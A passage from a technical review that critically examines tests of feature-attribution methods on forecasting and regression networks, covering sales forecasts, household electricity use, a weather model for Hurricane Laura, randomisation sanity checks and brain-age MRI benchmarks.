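Kechyn calls this a counterfactual attribution. The contributions and the baseline forecast always add up to the actual forecast, but the size of each contribution depends on the order, as it does for area and location in the house-price example. Kechyn acknowledges this and uses only one order.

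Kechyn prefers this method to adding up SHAP values within each group because the SHAP total for promotions was close to zero for items almost always on promotion. That total may be correct. If the reference data for such an item are also mostly promotion days, promotions don't explain why the forecast differs from the reference. Kechyn also objects that positive and negative SHAP values can cancel within a group. But if the model simply adds 3 for one promotion day and subtracts 3 for another, revealing both days together also leaves the forecast unchanged.

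The faithfulness tests delete or insert single input positions instead of groups. Both tests plot how far the altered forecast is from the original, and the score is the gap between the resulting curve and the curve for a random order. Kechyn ran them on 30 series drawn at random from the full set and repeated them with five random choices of the background data that SHAP uses as its reference.

| Test | Mean gap, first run | Range over five runs | Standard deviation between series |
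|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.24 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.269 to 0.284 | 0.44 |

All the mean gaps are statistically significant. Their narrow range over five runs shows only that the choice of background data matters little. Variation between series is a much larger source of uncertainty. With 30 series, the 95% confidence interval for the first run is about 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the ranking did no better than a random order for about one series in five on deletion and one in four on insertion. Kechyn likewise claims faithfulness for the population of series, not for every series. The paper doesn't give the units of the gaps, so it is hard to say whether 0.217 is large.

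A more serious problem is that the tested rankings appear to come from SHAP, since the results depend on its background data. The group-by-group method has a fixed order and a single baseline, so it needs no random background. Kechyn otherwise uses SHAP only for plots of individual days and for an analysis of promotions. If the rankings do come from SHAP, the tests support them but don't check the contributions of the groups, which are what the paper offers to users.

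A ranking that beats a random order contains some information about what the network responds to, but this is a weak test for a sales forecast. If the ranking covers both sales and promotions, it orders 180 positions, half of which are promotion flags. Most of those flags are probably zero in many series, and masking a zero does nothing if the baseline is also zero. Someone who has never seen the network could rank recent sales first, older sales next and promotion flags last, and would probably beat a random order easily. Kechyn doesn't compare SHAP with such a simple rule. The tests also measure only the size of each change, so they can't detect an attribution with the wrong sign.

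### What the sales study found about promotions

Kechyn then used the attributions to examine how much the network relies on promotions. For each of 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days, Kechyn divided the average absolute attribution on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, the mean was 2.70, and about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that promotions contribute little to the forecasts for most series.

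A ratio near 1 is weak support for that conclusion. Suppose the network adds w to a forecast for every promotion flag, and a share b of the background days have a promotion. Relative to this background, a promotion day contributes w(1 − b) and any other day contributes −wb. The ratio of their absolute values is

(1 − b)/b

which does not contain w at all. If half of the background days have a promotion, the ratio is 1 whether a promotion adds one packet or a thousand. (Kechyn's attributions for a day may include its sales as well, which would change the ratio but not make it a cleaner measure of promotions.)

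The network's accuracy is better evidence. A version trained without promotion flags had an error of 0.6137 on the competition's official measure, and adding the flags lowered it by less than 0.6%, to 0.6102. This is in effect a retraining test of a single feature, and it suggests that past promotions add little information beyond past sales. A network that also received planned promotions as input might rely on them much more.

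The study does not compare any attribution with the real effect of promotions or prices on sales. Kechyn stresses that a large contribution from promotions would mean that the network relies on them, not that they cause sales. A retailer could measure the real effect by running promotions in randomly chosen stores, but a mismatch with the attribution might come from errors in the network rather than in the attribution. The study checks only the forecasts against actual sales. Over 300 series, the predicted sales for each day of the week had a correlation of 0.78 with actual sales, but the network underestimated the differences between days.

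### When a test repeats the attribution's own calculation

Occlusion scores an input by how much the forecast changes when an average replaces that input. If a deletion test then replaces the top-ranked input with the same average, the forecast must change by exactly that amount, so the first step of the test only confirms that the calculation was correct. Later steps are more informative because they replace several inputs together and so include interactions.

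Kechyn's group contributions would be even more certain to pass an insertion test that used the same groups, order and baseline, because they are the steps of an insertion curve and the test would reproduce them exactly. The published tests avoid this by ranking individual positions with SHAP. But Kechyn doesn't specify the value that replaces a masked position, so we can't tell how closely it matches SHAP's background data. The exact sum of the contributions isn't evidence of faithfulness either because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, complete methods pass a completeness test trivially.

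The overlap is only partial in the study by Ozyegen and colleagues, because omission uses averages and the test uses random values. For a linear model, the two give the same expected result if both cover the same data, because the average effect of many random values equals the effect of their average. Omission therefore has an advantage on any model that is close to linear, but SHAP still scored better than omission on most of the AOPCR comparisons.

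A test can fail a correct attribution if it uses a different reference point, as the house prices showed, so sharing a replacement is not always a flaw. A tester can use the attribution's own replacement to check whether single contributions still predict the forecast when several inputs change together, then repeat the test with another plausible replacement to check whether the ranking holds more widely. Møller and colleagues used two kinds of replacement because the choice can affect the scores.

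### Electricity demand in Irish households

*Validating Explainer Methods* (Haag, Hopf and Staake, 2026) proposes three measures for numerical forecasts, which it calls consistency, stability and faithfulness. The paper tests them on data from 1,262 Irish households. The models use 14 characteristics, such as floor area and the number of adults, to estimate a household's yearly electricity use per square metre. They predict one number per household rather than a series, so the difficulties with several forecast steps do not arise.

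SHAP and LIME explained an XGBoost model. The other two methods, linear regression and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), are models that provide their own attributions. Linear regression has a fixed weight for each feature, while an EBM learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results.

Consistency measures whether attributions are similar across similar groups of households. Haag and colleagues divided the households into five groups with the same distribution of electricity use. For each feature, they tested whether the spread of its attributions differed significantly between the groups. The score is the percentage of features with no significant difference.

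Stability asks whether the same features come out on top for different kinds of household. An algorithm sorts the households into k clusters by similarity, and hⱼ is the number of clusters in which feature j has the greatest impact. If each cluster has one top feature, the formula simplifies to

stability = 1 − [ k/(k − 1) · Σ (hⱼ/k)(1 − hⱼ/k) ] / (1 − 1/p)

where p is the number of features. Suppose floor area comes top in eight of ten clusters and the number of adults in the other two. With 14 features, the stability is 0.62. It would be 1 if floor area came top in all ten. Haag and colleagues averaged the score over 2 to 50 clusters.

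The faithfulness test replaces the feature with the largest positive attribution with its average value, which should lower the prediction. It then does the same for the feature with the largest negative attribution, which should raise the prediction. The last two columns show the average changes in the prediction, apparently in kilowatt-hours per square metre.

| Method | R² of the model | Consistency | Stability | Top positive feature replaced | Top negative feature replaced |
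|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.670 | 100% | 0.697 | −7.27 | +6.37 |
| LIME | 0.670 | 85.7% | 0.634 | −6.88 | +5.54 |
| EBM | 0.613 | 92.9% | 0.716 | −7.91 | +5.06 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 14.3% | 0.660 | −5.32 | +6.20 |

Consistency and stability are not evidence of faithfulness. An attribution that gave every household the same numbers would score perfectly on both, whatever the model computed. If a model relies on electric heating in one kind of home and on the number of residents in another, as it may, a faithful attribution would show this difference and so score lower on stability. The consistency score also depends on the amount of data, because a smaller sample produces fewer significant differences.

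The 14.3% for linear regression illustrates the problem. Its attribution for a feature is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly right for a linear model. With fixed weights, these attributions can be more spread out in one group of households only if the feature itself is more spread out in that group. The low score must therefore come from the data or from refitting the model for each group, not from unfaithful attributions.

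The faithfulness test is circular in the way described above. For linear regression, replacing a feature with its average changes the prediction by exactly that feature's attribution, so replacing the feature with the largest attribution must produce the largest fall. Linear regression still has the smallest fall in the table, 5.32, because its model reacts less strongly than the others. Haag and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the change is built in for the models that explain themselves, but they still compare its size across all four methods. They also combine the three measures with the model's accuracy into an overall score, so a method can score higher because it explains a more accurate model. SHAP comes first with 0.930 and linear regression last with 0.220.

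Only SHAP and LIME explain the same model, so only their results can be compared directly. SHAP's top features changed the predictions more in both directions, by about 6% and 15%. Haag and colleagues did not test these differences for significance or include a randomly chosen feature as a control. With 14 features, a tester could replace each one in turn for every household and find the largest possible change, which would show how often SHAP and LIME picked the right feature.

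## A hurricane forecast: randomisation checks on a weather model

A global weather model has millions of inputs, compared with 14 in the Irish household models, and its attributions fill whole maps. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present a browser tool that displays such maps for weather and ocean models. They tested the attributions by deleting inputs and by scrambling the network's weights. Scrambling the weights should change any attribution that depends on what the network has learned.

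### Temperature and rain after landfall

Hurricane Laura made landfall in Louisiana at about 06:00 UTC on 27 August 2020. The network received the state of the atmosphere at 00:00 and 06:00 and predicted its state at 12:00. Its design follows GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind. The network passes information from a grid of points on the globe to a coarser mesh, between the points of the mesh, and back to the grid. The input consists of 166 fields, each containing the values of one variable across the globe at one of the two times. With about 29,000 grid points per field, the input has roughly 4.8 million entries.

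The network outputs a map of every variable, so Lucatelli and colleagues explained one number at a time. They explained two forecasts for a grid point in western Louisiana. The network predicted the temperature at a pressure of 925 hectopascals (less than a kilometre above sea level) accurately and the six-hour rainfall poorly.

They used Integrated Gradients, with the average climate as the reference point, and the faster Input×Gradient. The inputs were standardised, as at CERN, so both methods had practically the same reference point. To rank the fields, they calculated each field's attribution share by summing its absolute attributions over the globe and dividing by the total for all fields.

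For temperature, the temperature at the same height six hours earlier dominates the ranking, mostly at points close to the target. For rain, importance is spread fairly evenly across the fields. Geopotential (roughly, the height of the pressure surfaces) and temperature at higher altitudes rank highest, moisture and wind barely appear, and earlier rain is not in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate rain with large-scale circulation instead of its physical causes. A meteorologist would find the rain attribution implausible, but the fault could lie in either the network or the attribution.

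Completeness cannot show whether the attributions are faithful. The tool evaluates the gradient at only four points along the line from the reference point to the input, yet for Laura the attributions add up to 99.42% of the difference in temperature and 98.8% of the difference in rain. With 64 points, they add up to 99.99%. Lucatelli and colleagues treat the 64-point version as the ground truth for Integrated Gradients, but the close match only shows that the software has calculated the method's formula correctly.

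### Scrambling the weights or the targets

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced randomisation checks for image classifiers. They had noticed that some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture and uses no network at all. Their first check has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution of a prediction by the trained network.
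2. Replace the learned weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output downwards or in a single layer.
3. Compute the attribution again for the same input.
4. Measure how similar the two attributions are.

The other check is to scramble the training targets. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training images, trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its attributions with the original network's. In the weight check, the plain gradient changed a great deal, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, whichever layers they scrambled. This is a good reason not to use Guided Backpropagation to find out what a network has learned.

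The results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depended on whether the attributions were compared with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose a linear model has inputs of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With trained weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, Input×Gradient gives 8, −4, 2 and −1. With scrambled weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, it gives 8, 4, −2 and −1. The rank correlation between these lists is 0.2, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1, because every weight has an absolute value of 1 and so the absolute attributions equal the inputs.

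Adebayo and colleagues saw the same split on a large image classifier, where the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar drop for Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced the method's apparent failure to two choices: ignoring signs, and including pixels whose attribution is zero because of the reference point. When signs were kept and those pixels were left out, the attributions for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. Someone testing a regression model has little reason to drop the signs, since they show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

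Scrambling the weights works the same way for a continuous output, but shuffling the targets needs more care. If every house in a sales register gets another house's price, a network trained on the shuffled data may memorise the false prices, or it may predict close to the average price for every house. In the second case, f(x) − f(x′) is close to zero, and a faithful attribution has almost no difference to divide among the features. A low correlation with the original attribution would then mean little, so the tester should first confirm that the network reproduces the shuffled prices. Lucatelli and colleagues scrambled only the weights.

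### Noise that scores well

Many of these studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here A and B are matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so this factor is close to zero, which counts as the best result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a completely uninformative method can therefore get an excellent score. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

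They also show that a faithful attribution sometimes should stay similar. Many networks have skip connections, which copy values past a layer and have no weights to scramble. For example, a network might forecast temperature as

f = current temperature + learned correction

If the current temperature is 5 degrees above the reference value, it contributes 5 through the skip connection, even when the weights that compute the correction are scrambled. Lucatelli's weather network has such a connection for each target variable. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the check to test whether scrambling affects an attribution at all, but should not use it to rank the methods that pass.

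Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This lowered the largest difference in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one image classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the gap remained. The other repair does without a similarity measure:

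score = (H_scrambled − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, and a positive score means that scrambling has made the attribution more disordered. Pure noise scores about zero because it is equally disordered before and after. Hedström and colleagues justify the measure partly on the grounds that scrambling a classifier raises the entropy of its class probabilities. But a regression model that returns a single temperature has no class probabilities, so this argument does not apply directly.

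Whether a method passes can also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the check on specially designed images with several objects, so it gave no reason to prefer either method on those images.

### Five scrambled weather networks

Lucatelli and colleagues scrambled all the weights at once and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared the rankings of fields by Kendall's rank correlation. For the attribution maps they used Pearson correlation, because most of the 4.8 million entries have almost no influence on a given target, and these near-zero entries would have inflated a rank correlation.

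| Attributions compared | Purpose | Result for Hurricane Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network and scrambled networks | effect of the learned weights | always less similar than the scrambled networks are to each other |
| Scrambled networks with each other | control for the design and the input | more similar, for both maps and rankings |
| Either kind of network and the input itself | whether the attribution copies the input | almost no similarity for maps, some for rankings |

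The second row is a control for the network design and the input. The scrambled networks share both but have no learned weights, so the similarity between their attributions shows how much the design and input produce without any learning. An attribution method that ignored the weights would give equal similarity in the first two rows. Pure noise would too, with correlations near zero in both, so this version of the check removes the advantage for noise that Binder and colleagues found.

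The pattern also held for Input×Gradient, both for 50 randomly chosen targets and for 50 of the network's worst forecasts, at most ten of them from any one family of variables. This shows that the learned weights affect the attributions, but not that the attributions are correct. The skip connection may also have helped produce the pattern, since one large contribution that survives scrambling could make the scrambled networks look alike. Lucatelli and colleagues exclude that entry from their deletion tests but do not say whether they excluded it from these correlations.

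Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, got a less favourable result for the same two methods. On networks that assign temperature maps to decades, both did worse than the plain gradient on randomisation. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Bommer and colleagues scrambled one layer at a time and did not compare scrambled networks with each other.

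### Deleting entries and whole fields

For the deletion tests, Lucatelli and colleagues replaced inputs with their training averages, starting with the highest-ranked. They measured the change in the forecast as

|f(x) − f(x with inputs removed)|

in standard deviations of the target variable. They never removed the target's own value from six hours earlier, because the skip connection would make any ranking that began with it look good.

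| Test | Inputs removed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | entries with the largest absolute attributions | random order (average of three); order by the size of the input fields |
| Whole fields | fields with the largest attribution shares | random order (average of three) |
| One field at a time | each of the 166 fields alone | size of the input fields |

In the last test, they correlated the 166 changes in the forecast with the attribution shares, and then with the sizes of the input fields. For Laura, the fields with the largest inputs partly overlapped with those with the largest attributions, so the deletion curves alone could not show which of the two mattered. The changes correlated more strongly with the attribution shares than with input size. The results for the other 100 targets were clearer still, and Input×Gradient also did well.

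The single-entry test is easier to pass than it looks. A six-hour forecast depends mostly on nearby weather, so a random order begins almost entirely with irrelevant places on other continents. Someone who had never seen the network could probably beat a random order by removing the nearest grid points first. The score also averages the curve over a logarithmic scale, and the first thousand entries, or 0.02% of the input, take up about 45% of that scale.

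The tests on whole fields are stronger evidence because every field covers the globe, so distance gives none of them an advantage. They suggest that the strange ranking for rain reflects the network and not only an artefact of the attribution. The evidence is still indirect, because removing one field creates an impossible atmosphere, such as one with a hurricane's winds but average pressure everywhere.

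### What absolute change loses

Lucatelli and colleagues use absolute change because a forecast has no preferred direction. But absolute changes can mislead when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose fields A, B and C contribute 4, −3 and 1 millimetres of rain and the network adds them up, so the forecast is 2 millimetres above the reference value.

| Order of removal | Change after one field | After two | Average |
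|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (exact attribution, by size) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The exact attribution scores lower because removing B cancels most of the effect of removing A. An attribution of −4, 3 and −1 would also score 2.5, although every sign is wrong. Removing features in signed order, as Hama and colleagues did for house prices, would expose this error. With the correct attribution, A is removed first and the rain falls by 4, while with the reversed one, B is removed first and the rain rises by 3.

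Signs can also cancel within a field, as they can within Kechyn's groups of inputs. If the effects of geopotential in two regions cancel exactly, its attribution share can be large, yet removing the whole field leaves the forecast unchanged. The test would count this against a correct attribution. Bommer and colleagues use a version that keeps the signs, the correlation between

Σ φᵢ over a set S of inputs and f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

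over many random sets S. For the geopotential field, both quantities would be zero, as they should be. This version would suit the rain forecast for Laura, where the attributions to earlier rain are weak and have mixed signs.

### Similar inputs with different explanations

A stability check changes the input slightly and measures how much the attribution changes. Its premise is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar attributions. One common score, the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest value of

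‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

over small changes δ, and lower is better. Bommer and colleagues rescaled two stability scores so that random attributions get 0 and perfect stability gets 1. Every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which measure different things. So the check did little to help choose between them.

A faithful attribution can fail badly if the model has a sharp threshold. Suppose a model forecasts the temperature of a coastal town from the sea temperature a, the inland temperature b and the wind w, which is negative when it blows from the sea:

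f(a, b, w) = a if w < 0, and b if w ≥ 0

On two days, a and b are both 20 degrees, but w is −0.1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Each day's reference point has the same wind as that day and 10 degrees for both temperatures. The contributions of a, b and w are 10, 0 and 0 on the first day and 0, 10 and 0 on the second. The inputs are nearly the same and both forecasts are 20, yet the score is √200/0.2, or about 71. With winds of −0.001 and 0.001, it would be about 7,071. An attribution of 5, 5 and 0 on both days would be wrong both times but have a perfect score of 0.

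*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes the assumption that fails here, that a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also compare the change in the attribution with the change in the output or in the network's internal representation. The output doesn't help on the two coastal days because it does not change. The internal representation might help, since a network that has learned the threshold probably has units that switch with the wind.

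Stability is easiest to interpret when the input does not change. If LIME samples different masks and gives two different lists of features for the same prediction, the difference must come from the method.

### A wrong attribution that passes every check

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing a consistency check does not confirm an attribution, but failing one can be a reason to reject it, unless a skip connection or threshold in the model explains the failure.

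Swapping the Shapley values for area and location in every explanation of the three-feature house price gives the example house the estate agent's list, (110, 50, −20), which is complete but wrong. Scrambling the weights or shuffling the prices changes the swapped list just as it changes the correct one. Because the same two entries are swapped in every list, the correlation and distance between any two lists stay the same, so the wrong method gets exactly the same randomisation and stability scores as the right one. The insertion test does detect the error because it changes the features themselves, and in that test the agent's list scored half as much as the correct one.

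## Brain age from MRI scans: testing where the answer is known, then applying where it is not

Testing an attribution method on a task with a known answer can expose errors that consistency checks miss, but the predictions people most want explained rarely have a known answer. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) first tested attribution methods on brain-scan tasks for which they knew where in the brain the signal was. They then applied the methods to brain age prediction, for which the signal's location is unknown.

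To estimate brain age, a network learns to predict the ages of healthy people from MRI scans. If it overestimates a patient's age by many years, a disease may have changed the brain in ways that resemble ageing, and doctors want to know which parts of the scan raised the prediction. Siegel and colleagues compared 142 people with multiple sclerosis (MS) with similar healthy people. MS can enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The area around the ventricles mattered more in the patients according to LRP, Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM (which builds a coarse map from the activity of a late layer), but less according to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient.

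Siegel and colleagues argue that these explanations cannot both be true. That claim is too strong when one of the explanations comes from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the scan and so measures how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the scan, not how much each part contributes to it. But DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient do estimate contributions, and they agreed with SmoothGrad, so the difference between sensitivity and contribution can't explain the whole conflict.

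### Four stages, from one brain region to the whole brain

All the scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Siegel and colleagues chose what the network had to predict so that they would know where the signal was. They did not alter the scans whose predictions they explained.

| Stage | What the network predicts | Type | People | Where the signal should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
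| 1 | ten corrected measurements, each of one brain region | regression | about 45,700 | in that region |
| 2 | two "artificial diseases", each combining two of these measurements | classification | about 29,000 each | in either of the two regions |
| 3 | volume of white-matter lesions | regression | about 44,400 | in that person's lesions |
| 4 | age | regression | 27,513 for training, 1,172 for testing | unknown |

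Each task had its own 3D ResNet-50, a standard image network adapted to volumes. Besides the methods above, the comparison included Excitation Backprop, Guided GradCAM and four versions of LRP. For the first three stages, the main score was relevance mass accuracy:

RMA = Σ |φᵢ| inside the correct region / Σ |φᵢ| over the whole scan

where i runs over the voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan.

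The measurements in stage 1 include the volume of the hippocampus and the thickness of a fold of the cortex. Uncorrected, they would be poor targets, because brain regions tend to grow and shrink together. A network could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and a tester could not tell whether relevance at the ventricles was a mistake. Siegel and colleagues therefore took many measurements of other regions, extracted their main shared patterns p₁, p₂, … by principal component analysis, and kept only what these patterns could not predict:

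corrected value = measured value − (b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + …)

They removed between 15 and 425 patterns, choosing the number by looking at maps of where the corrected value correlated with the scans. As a check, they blanked out the target region and trained new networks on the altered scans. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00. For the caudate, it fell from 0.88 to 0.03. The brain stem was an exception, with an R² of 0.31 even when blanked out. (The paper gives the width of the extra margin that they blanked out as 20 millimetres in one place and 2 in another.)

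In stage 2, people counted as ill if one measurement was high and the other low. The networks were 83% and 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for always predicting "healthy". In stage 3, R² was 0.93, but Siegel and colleagues report no blanking test. Their masks show where the lesions are. The network probably gets most of its information from those areas, but it could also use signs that accompany lesions.

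### How LRP and GradCAM failed

The next table gives results for eight of the ten targets in stage 1. A hit means the correct region was among the three highest-ranked regions. A false alarm means that relevance more than 2 centimetres outside the region exceeded the 99th percentile of the relevance in and around it.

| Target | False alarms, four LRP versions | False alarms, SmoothGrad | Hits, GradCAM | Hits, SmoothGrad |
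|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

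With about 100 regions, a random ranking would score a hit about 3% of the time. GradCAM did worse than that on two targets, so it must have consistently highlighted the wrong regions. Its maps are coarse, but taking them from earlier, more detailed layers did not solve the problem.

LRP highlighted distant parts of the brain, especially where tissue meets fluid. Input×Gradient, which is the simplest form of LRP, performed well, so Siegel and colleagues suspect the special rules that the four versions use. Two versions rely on the α1β0 rule, which mixed up signs on the ocean maps. The other two use α2β1:

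Rⱼ = Σₖ ( 2zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − zⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻ ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ⁻ is the negative part of a contribution. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 3.9 receives 4 from one input and −0.1 from another. The rule passes 7.8 to the first input and −3.9 to the second. An input that hardly matters gets half as much relevance as the one that matters most, and RMA uses absolute values, so the minus sign doesn't reduce its share. This could produce false alarms like those in the table, although Siegel and colleagues have not tested which feature of the rules is responsible.

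The paper attributes the failures to the methods having been designed for photographs. On 7,769 photographs with outlined objects, LRP and GradCAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. But the photograph test differs from the brain-age test in more than the kind of image. Its task is classification rather than regression, and the network may use information outside an object's outline. The artificial-disease test also uses classification, so its results make it less likely that regression alone caused the failures.

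SmoothGrad did well on this benchmark, although a similar averaged gradient had almost no correlation with the known contributions on the ocean maps. The results can differ because the ocean benchmark scored signed amounts, while this one tests only where the large absolute values are. The gradient would also pass a test of location in the toy ocean, because it is non-zero at all three relevant points. So the brain benchmark gives no reason to read SmoothGrad values as years of age. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT, which also did well, partly because it needs no reference point. It needs none because it measures sensitivity instead of a contribution.

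### Relevance outside the correct region

Siegel and colleagues say that any relevance outside the target region in stage 1 is clearly an error, but their correction for brain size makes this doubtful. Suppose the volume of the hippocampus is h = g + l, where g follows the size of the whole brain and l is a local difference unrelated to g. The corrected target is l, which a network can compute as h − g by estimating g from the rest of the brain. Without the hippocampus, the network has only g, which is unrelated to l, so R² falls to zero, as it did in the blanking test. But when the hippocampus is present, this network uses the rest of the brain to compute l, so a faithful attribution must assign the rest of the brain some relevance. It is a suppressor variable, like the bowl whose weight is subtracted to find the weight of the flour.

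Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the supplement, but reply that medical users need to see the regions directly related to the target. That is a reason to want an attribution that is true to the data. They could have tested how much the network depends on the rest of the brain by blanking out everything except the target region and measuring the fall in R².

Suppressors probably don't explain LRP's poor score, because a cue spread across the brain would be unlikely to produce peaks stronger than those in the target region. But they may make SmoothGrad's score too high, because Siegel and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of each map before calculating RMA. Suppose a scan has 100,000 voxels, of which 1,000 in the target region have a relevance of 10 and the rest have 0.1. About half of the total relevance lies outside the region, so RMA is about 50% before the cutoff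 and 100% after it.

### Scoring a map of brain age

The fourth stage has no correct region, so Siegel and colleagues compared each map with earlier research on ageing:

1. They trained the network three times from different starting weights and explained its predictions for 1,172 healthy people.
2. They divided each person's brain into 191 regions, counting left and right separately.
3. They gave each region the 99th percentile of the absolute relevance of its voxels.
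4. They kept the higher score of each left and right pair, which left 101 regions.
5. They counted how many of the top 17 regions were among 17 regions linked to ageing.

They chose the 99th percentile so that a large region with a small relevant part would not rank too low, and a few stray voxels would not push a small region too high. However, the score reflects a region's highest relevance values, not its total contribution. For example, a region of 10,000 voxels, each with a relevance of 0.2, has a total of 2,000 but scores 0.2. A region of 100 voxels, with two at 5 and the rest at zero, has a total of 10 but scores 5.

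Siegel and colleagues report high overlap for SmoothGrad. Their main figure rescales the scores so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which shows the order of the methods but not the size of the overlap. A random ranking would get about 2.9 of the 17 regions right (17 × 17/101), so any result should be compared with this 17% baseline.

The 17 regions come from *Consistent neuroanatomical age-related volume differences across multiple samples* (Walhovd, Westlye and colleagues, 2009). It is a study of brain volumes in 883 people from five samples, although Siegel and colleagues call it a meta-analysis. All 17 structures it measured went on the list, including the brain stem, the only one that did not consistently differ with age. *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* also reports that the brain stem appears to grow until middle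 age.

The list covers most of the brain. It includes the cerebral cortex as a single region, but the 101 regions also include the individual folds of the cortex, and each fold counts as a miss. A network that predicted age entirely from 17 of these folds could therefore have a perfectly faithful map and still score at most one hit out of 17, even though ageing clearly affects the cortex.

An unfaithful method can also score well. Marking the 17 regions on every scan would score 100% without using a network. Five of the regions are fluid spaces, which have sharp edges, as does the brain stem. LRP tends to highlight such structures. A method that always highlighted these six would score 35%, twice the random level, whatever the network had learned.

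### From known signals to an unknown one

A method that finds known signals may also find the signal for age, provided that the networks and the signals are similar enough. The design of the network is the same in all four stages, and SmoothGrad also did well with a second design, DenseNet-121. That makes it less likely that its success depends on a peculiarity of ResNet-50. (The training was not identical, since the maximum learning rate for brain age was 100 times higher.)

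The signals are much less alike. Age affects many parts of the brain, and stage 1 was designed to remove this kind of shared variation. Most of stage 1's targets are therefore compact and local, while the age signal is probably neither. The two regions in stage 2 and the scattered lesions in stage 3 resemble the age signal more, but they are still patches with fairly clear borders.

A more similar task would combine all ten corrected measurements into one number:

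target = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

The tester would choose the weights, some positive and some negative. Such a target would spread the signal over much of the brain, as age does, and predicting it would still be a regression task. The tester would also know the sign and relative size of each measurement's contribution, which the present stages do not test. A University of Tübingen project running from 2026 to 2028 aims to extend this kind of benchmark to more networks and disease patterns, so better evidence may follow.

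Agreement with the literature cannot show that an attribution map is faithful, because it measures plausibility. Researchers know how ageing changes brains, but not which of these changes a particular network uses. *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-modal Neuroimaging* reports accurate age estimates from single parts of the brain as well as from whole scans, with average errors of 3.37 to 3.86 years. Two networks could therefore be equally accurate and rely on entirely different regions. That study explained its networks with LRP, so its maps are among those that Siegel and colleagues would like researchers to re-examine.

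A network may also use something unrelated to ageing. If older people move more in the scanner, their scans will be more blurred, and a network could estimate age partly from the blur. A faithful map would highlight the blurred edges and score badly against the list of 17 regions, while an unfaithful map of the hippocampus and ventricles would score better and hide the network's reliance on blur, which a doctor needs to know about. Even a map that highlights the correct locations can leave it unclear what the network is using. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) points out that relevant voxels do not show which biological feature they represent.

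### Importance maps made by adding noise

An earlier study, *Voxel-level Importance Maps for Interpretable Brain Age Estimation* (Bintsi, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021), relied on the literature without first testing its method on known signals. It used 13,750 UK Biobank scans of people aged 44 to 73. The researchers trained a network to predict age, with an average error of about 2.4 years, and then fixed its weights. A second network learned how much random noise it could add to each voxel without spoiling the prediction. Voxels where it could add only a little noise counted as important.

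The second network minimises

loss = (f(noisy scan) − y)² − r · log(mask)

where y is the person's real age, the mask sets the noise level between a minimum and a maximum, and r is 0.1. The first term punishes errors in the predicted age, and the second rewards noise. Raising the mask from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the second term by 0.1 × ln 5, or 0.16, so it is worthwhile only if the squared error rises by less than that.

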